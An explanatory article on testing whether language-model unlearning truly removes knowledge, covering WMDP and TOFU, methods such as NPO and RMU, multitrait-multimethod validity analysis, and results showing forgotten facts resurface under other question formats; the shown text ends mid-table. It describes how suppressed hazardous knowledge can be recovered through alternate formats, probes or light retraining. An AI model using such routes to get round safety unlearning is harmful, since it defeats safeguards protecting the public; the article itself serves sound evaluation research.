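# Testing whether a language model has truly lost a capability across question formats, languages and internal probes

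## What does it mean to say that a model has lost a capability?

Unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities while keeping the rest. Developers use it when a model has learned private details about a person, copyrighted text or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and training a new model without that material would cost too much. They then test the model and usually cite a low score on questions about the unwanted material as proof of success. The strength of this evidence depends on what else could have caused the low score.

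A tester can check whether a model knows the year the novelist Stephen King was born by asking directly ("When was Stephen King born?"), leaving a blank in a sentence for the model to fill, or listing several years and asking for the letter of the right one. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, describe how a model trained on question-and-answer pairs to unlearn such facts may fail the direct question but still fill the blank with 1947 or pick the right letter. A tester who used only the direct question would wrongly report that the model had forgotten the year.

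Knowing a fact involves more than answering one particular question correctly, so the result is not odd. A model that knows King's birth year will state it or pick it out under a range of reasonable conditions, but it may still fail under one of them. Saying that the model has lost the fact is therefore a strong claim, because it covers every way of asking, including ways that nobody has tried.

### The models and the data

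An unlearning study compares at least two models, the *base model* before unlearning and the *unlearned model* after it. The *forget set* is the material the model should lose, such as passages about King. The *retain set* is the material it should keep, such as passages about other novelists and the world at large. The *target* is the knowledge or ability that unlearning should remove. It is broader than the forget set, which contains only some of the texts that express that knowledge or ability.

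A *reference model* is a comparable model that never trained on the forget set, used as a standard of comparison. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the field's traditional goal as an unlearned model that behaves indistinguishably from one retrained on the retain set alone. The survey describes such retraining as generally infeasible for large language models because the training data are vast and often unavailable to outsiders. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses "reference model" for the base model, which is nearly the opposite meaning.

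### How unlearning methods work

Most methods continue to train the base model with two goals at once. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the quantity to minimise as

ℓ_f(θ; D_f) + λ ℓ_r(θ; D_r),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, D_f and D_r for the forget and retain sets, and λ for the weight that retention gets. They sort twelve recent methods into three families, which differ mainly in the forget term ℓ_f.

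One family of unlearning methods raises the loss on the text to be forgotten. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which makes the training text more probable, and gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. The procedure has no built-in stopping point, and Zhang and colleagues found that models soon wrote gibberish and lost their general usefulness, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), uses the ratio between a forget text's probability in the new model and in the base model, so that the updates shrink once the text has become improbable.

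Another family of methods disrupts the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes between receiving a text and producing an answer. In representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), training pushes these numbers towards a random vector whenever the model processes text containing the knowledge to be removed, so that later layers receive little usable information. A retain term in the training loss discourages changes to the representations of ordinary text.

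The remaining family of methods trains the model to refuse, using questions about the target paired with replies such as "I don't know". A variant uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the refusal as the preferred reply and the model's original answer as the dispreferred one. Both versions can change how the model responds to these questions without changing what it knows.

### Two test sets, and what a guesser would score

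Much of the evidence on unlearning comes from two test sets. One is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It uses four-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The team filtered out sensitive information and wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material, reasoning that a model without this surrounding knowledge would be of little help with the rest. *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, describes a version with 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

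On WMDP's four-choice questions, a model that knows nothing and guesses will be right 25% of the time, which is called the *chance level*. Li and colleagues tested an early form of their method, then called CUT, on the open model Zephyr-7B. Accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. A model guessing on all 1,273 biology questions would score between about 22.6% and 27.4% in nineteen tests out of twenty, so 29.3% is close to chance but slightly above it. A score far below 25% would not be a better sign of forgetting, because a model has to tell the right answer from the wrong ones to avoid it that consistently.

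Chance accuracy is also only a rough baseline for a model that lacks the knowledge being tested. A model with no training in virology may still rule out an implausible option and so score above 25% without having any of that knowledge.

WMDP measures what a model knows, which differs from what it can do with that knowledge. Li and colleagues note that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to combine what it knows into the steps of making a weapon. Conversely, a model that has lost a fact might still complete a task that requires it, by working the fact out or finding it in a document that the user supplies. Unlearning requests sometimes name whole abilities or biases, but according to Qiu and colleagues, researchers usually turn such requests into a set of sample texts. Most of the available evidence therefore concerns facts, and extending a conclusion from facts to tasks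 requires further argument.

The other test set, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), uses invented people, because someone like King appears in too many texts for anyone to train a matching model that has read none of them. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers on each, 4,000 pairs in all. Researchers first train a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors appear nowhere else, researchers know the source of every fact and need only a short round of training on the remaining authors to make a reference model. They also ask the model about those remaining authors, real authors and the world in general to measure how much the forgetting damages other knowledge.

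TOFU's answers are free text, so there is no 25% guessing rate to compare with. A model could occasionally guess a birthplace, but almost never a full name. Maini and colleagues instead compute a *truth ratio* for each question, which is the average probability the model gives to several false answers divided by the probability it gives to a reworded true one, adjusted for length. A ratio near zero means the model gives the true answer a much higher probability than the false ones. The researchers then test statistically whether the unlearned model's ratios differ from the reference model's.

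### Five readings of a low score

Li and colleagues write that a model with a low WMDP score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. They acknowledge that an unlearned model may keep the knowledge and refuse to answer, so they also examined its internal states. Refusal is one of several alternatives to real loss, and a tester would expect a different result from each when testing the same capability in a second format.

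| Reading | What has happened | What to expect in a second format |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The target is no longer in the model | Failure again, at about the rate of a model that never learned it |
| Suppression | The target is still there, but training has pushed down some of the answers that express it | Success in formats that call for other answers |
| Learned refusal | The model declines questions on the topic | Refusal where the question resembles the training examples, possible success where the format leaves no room to decline |
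| Lost answer form | The model cannot produce the kind of answer the test demands | Success once the format supplies that form or does without it |
| General damage | The model has become worse at much else | Failure again, and failure on retained material too |

A model that has learned to refuse also still has the target capability, so learned refusal is strictly a kind of suppression. It has its own row because a reader can often see it in the output and because multiple-choice scoring can miss it. On WMDP, Li and colleagues compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and count the highest as the model's answer. "I don't know" is not an option, so a model that declines every question in conversation can keep most of its score. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that refusal-trained models looked much less thoroughly unlearned than the other families when scored by letter.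 With free answers, results within the refusal-trained family varied far more, and DPO did best.

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) gives a formal reason why suppression tends to leave gaps. For a given question, let S be the set of answers that express the target, and let A be the set of answers whose total probability training pushes down to at most α. If A leaves out part of S, the target can leak through the omitted answers. For example, training that makes "1947" improbable after King's name does not constrain the letter that stands for 1947 in a list. The developer can widen A to close the gap, but A then includes answers that a model trained only on the retain set would also give, with total probability ρ. If ρ is greater than α, the unlearned model cannot match that model. Suppressing every year of the 1940s would catch more ways of dating King's birth, but a model that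 had never read about King would sometimes guess one of those years.

A model can also lose the form of an answer, which is easier to overlook. In TOFU, the answer to a question about an author's name is a stock sentence that ends with the name. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) made models forget ten of the authors, then trained them on name questions about different authors. The forgotten names came back. Training on other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born, brought back less, even though those questions mentioned the names. This pattern would make sense if unlearning had disrupted the stock sentence more than the link between an author and a name.

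A model that picks the wrong option on a multiple-choice question can also be unable to write a coherent answer to it. Fan and colleagues show this with Llama-3 8B Instruct after unlearning with NPO or RMU. On a WMDP question, the model chose a wrong option, which counts as successful unlearning, but it produced nonsense when it had to write out an answer. Whether this failure is local or a sign of general damage depends on how the model writes about other subjects, so more questions about the target can't settle it.

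Results on the retain set can help show whether a model has lost specific knowledge or become worse overall. Ye and colleagues asked models to spell out their answers character by character. After NPO, the probability that Mistral-7B gave to the correct answer fell from 27.4% to 5.6% on the forget set and from 26.8% to 7.6% on the retain set. They attributed the apparent forgetting largely to a general decline, and the two drops are so similar that it is hard to interpret them otherwise. A model may also refuse some questions, answer others and have become worse overall, all at the same time.

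The remaining possibility is that the capability has been removed, which is what developers hope for, but researchers disagree about how deep removal has to go. In the strict sense, a capability is gone only if the model must be taught it again to regain it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a looser test, under which knowledge counts as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it while the model's weights stay the same. RMU and NPO count as erasure by that standard, although the paper acknowledges that light further training can restore some of the knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) also requires that no one can recover the target from the model's internal representations. It argues that changes to the final stage, which turns representations into words, can make the outputs uninformative while earlier layers still encode the answer.

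*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of unlearning, from weakest to strongest. In behavioural suppression, the model stops giving the answers in response to ordinary prompts. In representation-level attenuation, the internal traces are weaker but partly recoverable. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one that never saw the forget set, and none of the families of methods reviewed in the paper achieves this. The paper places most gradient-based methods, a group that includes NPO, at the weakest level. The same NPO-trained model can therefore count as erased in one paper and as merely suppressed in another, even if both papers agree on how it behaves.

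## How can a test design separate a capability from the format in which it is tested?

Psychologists found that scores can mislead long before anyone tested language models. In 1920, Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality had a correlation of 0.63. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) Thorndike thought this was unreasonably high. Raters' general impressions of a teacher probably influenced both ratings, so part of each score would have come from the rating procedure rather than from the teacher's intelligence or voice.

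Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a *trait*, which is what the tester wants to measure, and a *method*, which is how the tester measures it. *Method variance* is the part of the differences in scores that comes from the method. To estimate it, a tester has to measure several traits by several methods and correlate all the results. With only one method, two tests might correlate because the traits are similar or because the method is the same, and the tester can't tell which from the data.

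A tester can apply this design to unlearning by treating areas of knowledge as the traits, question formats as the methods, and language models as the test-takers. The tester might collect 200 models, made by applying different unlearning methods at different strengths to several base models, and test each one on virology (the target), general biology (adjacent knowledge) and history (unrelated knowledge). Each model answers both multiple-choice and free-answer questions on every subject, which gives six scores per model.

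### Reading the matrix

The table below shows invented correlations between those six scores across the 200 models. Only the lower half is filled in, since a correlation is the same in both directions.

| | Virology, choice | Biology, choice | History, choice | Virology, free | Biology, free | History, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, choice | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Biology, choice | 0.40 | (0.80) | | | | |
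| History, choice | 0.40 | 0.40 | (0.80) | | | |
| Virology, free | **0.50** | 0.10 | 0.10 | (0.80) | | |
| Biology, free | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.10 | 0.40 | (0.80) | |
| History, free | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.40 | 0.40 | (0.80) |

The values in brackets form the *reliability diagonal*. Each is the correlation between a test and a repeat of it, such as a second set of multiple-choice virology questions. The two triangles below them, in the top left and bottom right of the table, contain correlations between different subjects tested in the same format. Campbell and Fiske call these heterotrait-monomethod values, and each triangle and its reliabilities form a *monomethod block*.

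The square at the bottom left is a *heteromethod block*, which compares the two formats. The bold values on its diagonal, which Campbell and Fiske call the *validity diagonal*, are correlations between the same subject in different formats. The values on either side of the diagonal are correlations between different subjects in different formats.

Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale of agreement between measurements of the same trait. Reliability is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Comparing two wordings of the same multiple-choice question therefore tests reliability more than validity. A free answer is a more independent check, and so is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read an answer from the model's internal representations.

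Campbell and Fiske then set four conditions:

- The values on the validity diagonal should be clearly above zero, and large enough to be worth pursuing. This is *convergent evidence*: models that do well on virology in one format also do well on it in the other.
- Each of these values should exceed the correlations in its row and column that share neither trait nor method. In the table, 0.50 has to beat 0.10.
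- Each should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Here 0.50 has to beat 0.40. If it fails, knowing which format a test used says more about a model's score than knowing its subject.
- The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern everywhere. If virology goes more closely with biology than with history in multiple choice, it should do so in free answers and across formats too.

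The last three conditions supply *discriminant evidence*, which shows that a test measures its own trait and not others. Campbell and Fiske say the second condition seems too obvious to state, but they found that published tests often failed it.

They also found that the comparison with same-method correlations was the hardest to pass. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their peers on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. Peer ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The peer ratings may mostly have reflected how much the other children liked each child, but someone who saw only those ratings might have concluded that courteous children are also honest.

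Experiments with rats gave a similar result. Hunger and thirst measured in an activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as highly as repeated measurements of either one. Hunger measured in the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box.

### Choosing the subjects and formats

According to Campbell and Fiske, two clearly distinct methods are enough to show convergence, but a matrix gives discriminant evidence only about the traits a tester has included. In their example, a test of social poise could probably distinguish it from an interest in art without much trouble, but the test should also distinguish it from leadership, which is harder. In the invented study, history is the easy comparison, like art, and general biology is the harder one, like leadership. A matrix with only virology and history could not show whether unlearning had also removed ordinary biology.

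If two formats give different results for the target, Campbell and Fiske suggest that both may measure the trait poorly, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. The last possibility matters for unlearning because recognising the right answer in a list and producing it unaided could be partly separate abilities. A model might then lose one and keep the other, so whether it has "lost virology" would depend on which ability is meant.

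Whether variation counts as method or trait also depends on the tester's purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a model has forgotten a fact will treat the language of the question as method, while someone studying how well the model works in Swahili will treat it as the trait. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, argue that researchers should therefore analyse method and trait in the same way, and they show that evidence for one counts against the other. In data on 18,047 eighth-grade students, confidence in mathematics correlated at 0.51 with confidence in physics and at 0.35 with wanting to do well in mathematics for its practical rewards. The difference of 0.16 is evidence for a general trait of confidence and equally strong evidence against treating mathematics as the stronger common factor.

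### A model of where the scores come from

Campbell and Fiske compared correlations by eye. Later researchers wrote down a statistical model that could produce them, which Maul (2013), in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, sets out in its best-known form. For one test of trait i by method j, it amounts to

score = τ + λT + γM + e.

Here T is how much of the trait a language model has, M is how well it handles the method, and e is random error. The *loadings* λ and γ are the weights of the trait and the method in this test. The *intercept* τ is the score a language model with average T and average M would get. The statistical model assumes that T, M and e are uncorrelated, though traits may correlate with each other, and so may methods.

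Maul points out that M, despite its name, is a property of whoever takes the test. For people, it might be a talent for speaking, which helps in oral exams on any subject. For language models, it might be skill at picking the right letter in multiple-choice questions, or a trained habit of declining to answer open-ended ones.

If all scores are standardised, so that each has a variance of 1, the squared loadings are shares of variance. The invented table assumes that the trait accounts for 50% of the variance in every test, the method for 30% and error for 20%. It also assumes that any two subjects correlate at 0.2 and that the two formats are independent. The correlations then follow:

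- same subject, different format: 0.50
- different subject, same format: 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.40
- different subject, different format: 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10

A repeat of the same test shares both the trait and the method, which gives the reliability of 0.80.

Suppose instead that the trait accounts for 35% and the method for 45%. The reliability is still 0.80, so each test looks as dependable as before. But the same-subject correlation falls to 0.35, and the same-format correlation rises to 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.45 = 0.52, so multiple-choice scores in virology now predict multiple-choice scores in history better than they predict free-answer scores in virology. A researcher who used only multiple choice would see consistent results and could not detect the problem.

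If the formats are independent, the correlation between scores on the same subject in different formats is higher than the correlation between scores on different subjects in the same format only if the method's share of the variance is less than (1 − ρ) times the trait's share, where ρ is the correlation between subjects. For example, if ρ is 0.2, the method's share must be less than 80% of the trait's.

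This makes adjacent knowledge a demanding comparison. If virology and general biology correlate at 0.6, the original shares of 50% and 30% give a same-format correlation of 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.60, which is above 0.50. The tests then fail the condition even though they are as good as before. Correlations between subjects are likely to be high in language models, because a larger model tends to know more about everything. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites work which found that simple factor models tend to capture a model's size instead of any specific capability. A sample that mixes small and large base models would have this problem. Comparing models of one size, or subtracting each base model's score from the scores of its unlearned versions, should reduce it.

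Formats that resemble each other cause the opposite error, inflating the correlation between tests of the same subject. If the two formats' method factors correlate at 0.5, the same-subject correlation in the original example rises from 0.50 to 0.65, although the tests measure the subject no better. The correlation between different subjects in different formats also rises, from 0.10 to 0.25, so the gap between the two correlations stays at 0.40. Campbell and Fiske therefore advise paying more attention to this gap than to the absolute size of the same-subject correlation.

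### Why the model is hard to fit

This calculation often cannot be run backwards to find the shares of trait and method from the observed correlations. The invented table came from a trait share of 50% and a method share of 30%, with subjects correlated at 0.2 and independent formats. The same table would result if trait and method each accounted for 40%, the subjects were unrelated and the formats correlated at 0.25. The same-subject correlation would be 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.50, the same-format correlation would be 0.40, and the correlation between scores that differ in both subject and format would be 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. Because both accounts predict the same correlations, testing more models would not show which is true.

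A statistical model is not *identified* when different values of its parameters fit the data equally well. This must happen when the model has more unknowns than there are variances and covariances to estimate them from. Two traits and two methods give four tests, which have ten variances and covariances. The full factor model has fourteen unknowns: four trait loadings, four method loadings, four error variances and two correlations between factors. Three traits and three methods give 45 variances and covariances for 33 unknowns. *Analysis of Multitrait Multimethod Matrices* therefore gives three of each as the minimum, unless the researcher adds further restrictions.

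Meeting the minimum matrix size does not guarantee a usable result. When loadings are nearly equal, as in the invented table, even a larger matrix contains little information for choosing between the rival accounts. In *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, Marsh and Bailey fitted the full model to 255 matrices from a survey of American schoolboys and 180 from simulated data. The model gave a proper solution for only 24% of the real matrices and 22% of the simulated ones. In the other cases, the calculation failed to converge or returned impossible values, such as a negative variance. Small matrices from small samples gave proper solutions least often. They cite advice to use at least 100 cases and preferably 200, and suspect that this kind of model needs more.

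In an unlearning study, each case is a model, so 200 cases means 200 models, and these should not be near-copies of one another. Fifty checkpoints from one training run share a base model, a forget set and a random seed, so they provide much less information than fifty separate runs.

There are several ways around this difficulty, each with a drawback. Marsh and Bailey favour the *correlated uniqueness* model, which has no method factors. Instead, it lets the parts of two scores that the measured traits don't explain correlate if the tests share a method. It gave proper solutions for 99% of the real matrices and 96% of the simulated ones, and in the simulations its estimates were also closer to the true values. But it assumes that the effects of different methods are unrelated, which would be doubtful for multiple choice in English and multiple choice in French.

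Another approach drops the method factor for one format and treats that format as the standard. The remaining method factors then describe how the other formats depart from it. *Analyzing Statistical Mediation with Multiple Informants* favors this version because its factors are clearly defined. However, the choice of standard affects what counts as the capability. If free answers are the standard, "knowing virology" means being able to write about it, and skill at multiple choice is treated as a departure.

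The right statistical model also depends on how the tester picked the methods. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, distinguish interchangeable methods, drawn at random from a larger set, from structurally different ones. They suspected that some of the usual failures of these models come from fitting a model meant for one kind of method to data from the other. Ten paraphrases of a question are close to interchangeable, but a multiple-choice test, a free answer and an internal probe are structurally different, so it would make little sense to treat them as random draws from a pool of formats.

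Marsh and colleagues offer a less ambitious remedy. They report that the full model can fail even on data simulated to fit it, and that experts do not agree on a replacement. They propose measuring each combination of trait and method with several items, estimating the correlations with random error removed, and then applying the original conditions to those correlations with proper significance tests. This would suit language models well, since items are easy to add. It would also fix a weakness of the original procedure, in which an unreliable test has lower correlations with other tests and can make another test seem to contain more method variance than it does. The approach does not divide each score into trait and method shares, but a tester who wants to know whether the formats give consistent results for the target may not need that.

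### With only one unlearned model

All of this requires many models, and a developer usually has only one to defend. A single model has one score per test, which isn't enough to calculate a correlation. Adding the base model doesn't help, because two points always lie on a straight line. The correlation between two tests would therefore be 1 or −1 whenever the two models' scores differ on both.

Correlating results across facts partly solves the problem. If each virology fact appears in both formats, a tester can check whether the model misses the same facts in both. Testers can't do this across subjects, because no particular fact about viruses corresponds to a particular fact about the French Revolution. The approach can therefore provide convergent evidence but not discriminant evidence.

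The better option is to keep the grid of subjects and formats and fill it with the changes from before to after unlearning. The invented example below gives accuracy in per cent. The figure in brackets is the share of its above-guessing accuracy that the model has lost, assuming that guessing scores 25% on multiple choice and zero on the other formats.

| | Multiple choice | Fill in the blank | Free answer |
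|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (target) | 65 → 27 (95%) | 50 → 41 (18%) | 45 → 38 (16%) |
| General biology | 70 → 66 (9%) | 55 → 52 (5%) | 50 → 48 (4%) |
| History | 60 → 58 (6%) | 45 → 44 (2%) | 40 → 38 (5%) |

The top row shows that the training removed almost all of the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions about the target but hardly affected its answers in other formats. Most of the knowledge is therefore still there, and the training has suppressed one way of showing it. The first column alone would look like an excellent result, because the target knowledge seems almost gone there and other knowledge is nearly intact.

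Large losses across the top row, with small losses in the other rows, would be both convergent and discriminant evidence. Large losses down one column would suggest that the model can no longer handle that format in any subject, and large losses in all nine cells would suggest general damage.

A drop in one cell of the grid means little unless the model knew the material before unlearning. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites a finding, from work on models that handle both images and text, that benchmarks become unreliable when the model had not properly memorised the target. If the base model scores 28% on a four-choice virology test, a later 26% is not evidence of lost knowledge, because both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. Comparing the two scores within a cell also assumes that a given score reflects the same knowledge before and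 after unlearning. This property is called measurement invariance, and unlearning may break it.

### Scores at the floor

Even for a tester who has 200 models, correlations are least informative when unlearning works, because they depend on differences between the models. If every model has completely lost its knowledge of virology, their scores differ only by chance.

Suppose each model answers 200 four-choice questions in English and 200 in French, and its true accuracy is the same in both languages. If true accuracy across models has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the two sets of scores will correlate at about 0.95. Now suppose unlearning has pushed all the models down to around 25%, with a standard deviation of only 1 point in true accuracy. Guessing alone produces a standard deviation of about 3 points on a test of this length, so the correlation drops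 to about 0.10, even though each model's true accuracy is still the same in both languages. If the questions require free answers and no model names any author correctly, all scores are zero and the correlation is undefined.

Successful removal would therefore fail the most basic of Campbell and Fiske's conditions. They warned that a narrow range of ability lowers correlations, and considered the problem more serious when the range is narrow for some traits and wide for others. Unlearning aims to produce that imbalance by reducing the target capability to the floor and leaving everything else untouched, so someone reading the matrix mechanically would conclude that the history tests work and the virology tests do not.

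Adding base models to the sample would restore the range of scores, but the correlation between formats would then mostly reflect that base models score differently from unlearned ones in both formats. The size of the correlation would depend on how many models of each kind the tester included.

Shared absence shows up in the level of the scores. If a capability has gone, every format should give about the score of a model that never had it, such as 25% in multiple choice and close to zero in free answers. Marsh and colleagues note that researchers later added agreement in average level to the original guidelines. Level also matters because, as Maul observes, defining method effects by variance leaves out any effect that moves all scores equally. If a flaw in some multiple-choice questions gave away the answer and added ten points to every model's score, all the correlations would stay the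 same. The extra points would appear only in the intercept τ, which the matrix leaves out, but they would decide whether a model seemed to score no better than chance.

The correlations can therefore help a researcher choose tests. Across models that still vary in what they know, they show which formats measure knowledge of the subject and which mainly measure skill with the format itself. The researcher can then judge whether a particular model has lost the target knowledge by its scores in the formats that measure the subject, rather than by the correlations.

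### What happened when researchers tried this on language models

The fullest applications so far concern personality. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, that measure the same five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. To get variation, the team put 50 short self-descriptions, such as a liking for remodelling homes, in front of the items and combined them with five sets of instructions and five answer scales. This gave 1,250 sets of answers per model. The units in each matrix are these prompts, so the correlations describe how one model's answers vary with the prompt and do not compare models.

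| Model | Average same-trait correlation | Average lead over different-trait correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |

As discriminant evidence, the team required correlations between measures of the same trait to exceed those between different traits by an average of at least 0.40. Convergence alone is not enough, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on the two questionnaires agreed closely, but its scores for different traits were also correlated. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, failed throughout, possibly because they could not use a rating scale. An unlearned model that could no longer handle a test's format would produce the same near-zero correlations, and nobody could infer from them what it knew.

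The study is also a fairly lenient test of convergence. The two questionnaires differ in length and theoretical background, but both ask the model to rate short statements on a scale. This similarity puts the test some way towards the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum. The same-trait correlations in the table are higher than those between different traits on *different* questionnaires, but this is the easier of the two comparisons.

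Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, used three methods that differ much more from one another. They had language models play 75 well-known people and fictional characters and measured six traits. The model rated statements about itself in character, chose between courses of action in 30 everyday situations, and wrote free answers that another model scored. Combining five ways of describing the characters with four models gave 20 separate matrices and 360 tests of each condition.

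The same-trait correlation was significantly above zero in 99% of the tests. It exceeded the correlations between measures that shared neither trait nor method in 79% of the tests, and between measures that shared only the method in 71%. All three conditions held in 68%. Checking only for convergence would have suggested almost complete success, even though nearly a third of the tests failed at least one of the stricter comparisons.

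The failures were concentrated in particular traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every time. For creative imagination, the correlations between formats were moderate but exceeded the same-method correlations in only 18% of tests. In two other sets of personas, drawn from real users' conversations with chatbots, all three conditions held in 75% of tests for one set and 63% for the other, and respectfulness and emotional volatility again passed every time. An overall pass rate for a set of unlearning tests could hide a similar split, with some topics measured well and others hardly at all.

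Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the methods agreed in level by comparing the ordinary correlation with Lin's concordance coefficient, which is lower when two sets of scores differ in average or spread. For assertiveness in one of the conversation datasets, self-ratings and choices in situations correlated at 0.75, but the concordance was only 0.43. The two methods ranked the personas similarly but disagreed about how assertive they were. Lin's coefficient doesn't solve the problem of scores at the floor, because it is the ordinary correlation multiplied by a penalty and so shrinks towards zero when the correlation does.

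Their main caution is that one model produced all three sets of answers for a persona, so a style peculiar to that model might raise the agreement between them. This applies to unlearning too, because a single language model's answers in different formats are never as independent as, say, a pupil's own report and a teacher's.

Sakhawat and colleagues take the idea in a more theoretical direction. They represent a model's answers as points in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and write any observed shift as

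Δ_observed = Δ_trait + Δ_method + ε,

where the method part comes from changes such as rewording or translating the question, and ε is random error. They then sort nine existing measures of model behaviour into three groups, covering instability, position and breadth of views.

They call the result a multitrait-multimethod matrix, but it is a classification and contains no correlations. The groups also don't share methods. Rewording and translation, for instance, appear only under instability, so even with data the table could not be used to compare different traits under the same method.

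One of their measures would still be useful for judging whether a model's answers depend on language. They divide the average distance between its answers in different languages by the distance that rewording produces within one language. A ratio near 1 means that translation changes the answers no more than rewording does. The same correction would help with the before-and-after grid above, where a ten-point gap between two formats matters only if different wordings within one format give a smaller gap.

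Sakhawat and colleagues restrict their framework to answers whose meaning changes gradually, such as political positions. They exclude formal logic, arithmetic and computer code, where a tiny change in the text, such as replacing a plus with a minus, can completely change the result. The framework therefore doesn't cover some of the capabilities developers most want to remove, such as writing working attack code. The same problem probably affects many plain facts. Stephen King was born in 1947, but the wrong answer "1948" is close to "1947" in almost any space of meanings.

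A literature search found no published unlearning study with a full multitrait-multimethod matrix. (The cross-format leakage matrix used in some work on faulty tests is a different kind of table.) The field has only the two partial designs that Campbell and Fiske saw most often in psychology in 1959. Some studies test several subjects in one format, as Li and colleagues did when they compared multiple-choice scores on hazardous knowledge with those on general knowledge. Others test a single target in several formats.

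## Does forgetting in one question format carry over to other formats?

Studies that test the same target in several formats mostly find that forgetting carries over only partly. The extent depends on the unlearning method and the kind of answer the new format requires.

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed 72 unlearning papers from that year and found that 82% judged success by one set of questions about the forget set and another about the retain set. A different type of question can overturn such a result. The paper cites a model trained on sentence completions to unlearn the Harry Potter books. Other researchers found that it still answered multiple-choice questions about the books accurately.

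To find out how common this is, Ye and colleagues, who supplied the example of Stephen King's birth year, built a test set called ORT. Its targets are 200 well-known real people, and it asks about each of them in four formats:

- a direct question, which the model answers in words
- a sentence with a blank to fill
- a multiple-choice question on the same fact as the blank, which the model answers with a letter
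- the direct question again, with an instruction to spell out the answer character by character

The spelled answers matter because a language model reads and writes *tokens*, chunks of text that are often whole words. The word "author" looks much the same to a reader whether it is one token or six separate letters, but these are different outputs for the model. Multiple choice covers the same facts as the blanks, and the spelled answers cover the same facts as the direct questions, so a difference between the two formats in either pair can't come from the choice of facts.

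The team tested four unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Gradient ascent and NPO trained on ordinary text about a person, while refusal tuning and DPO trained on questions paired with refusals. The main results are averages across 100 of the people, with a separate unlearned model for each. The score is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. All the questions are plain ones an ordinary user might ask, and none are designed to trick the model.

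Ye and colleagues describe two ways in which forgetting failed to carry over. Refusal tuning had less effect the further the format was from the training examples. On Llama 3, it cut the probability of the correct answer by 58% for direct questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank questions and only 6% for multiple choice. Gradient ascent worked about equally well on direct and fill-in-the-blank questions, with cuts of 42% and 49%, but the cuts were only 20% on multiple choice and 15% on spelled answers, which use tokens that its training had never suppressed.

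### How much of the drop belongs to the target

These figures combine the loss of the target with changes that affect every question. ORT includes retain-set questions in the same four formats, so a reader can subtract the retain-set drop from the forget-set drop. The table does this for Llama 3, in percentage points, with the raw forget-set drop in brackets.

| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled answer |
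|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 34.0 (42.5) | 28.0 (49.0) | 11.7 (20.0) | 10.4 (14.6) |
| NPO | 40.5 (46.8) | 32.1 (53.4) | 12.7 (19.6) | 12.0 (17.3) |
| Refusal tuning | 10.0 (58.1) | 4.9 (34.0) | 0.4 (5.7) | 5.3 (19.2) |
| DPO | 15.9 (48.9) | 6.9 (27.3) | 3.3 (4.5) | 5.6 (11.6) |

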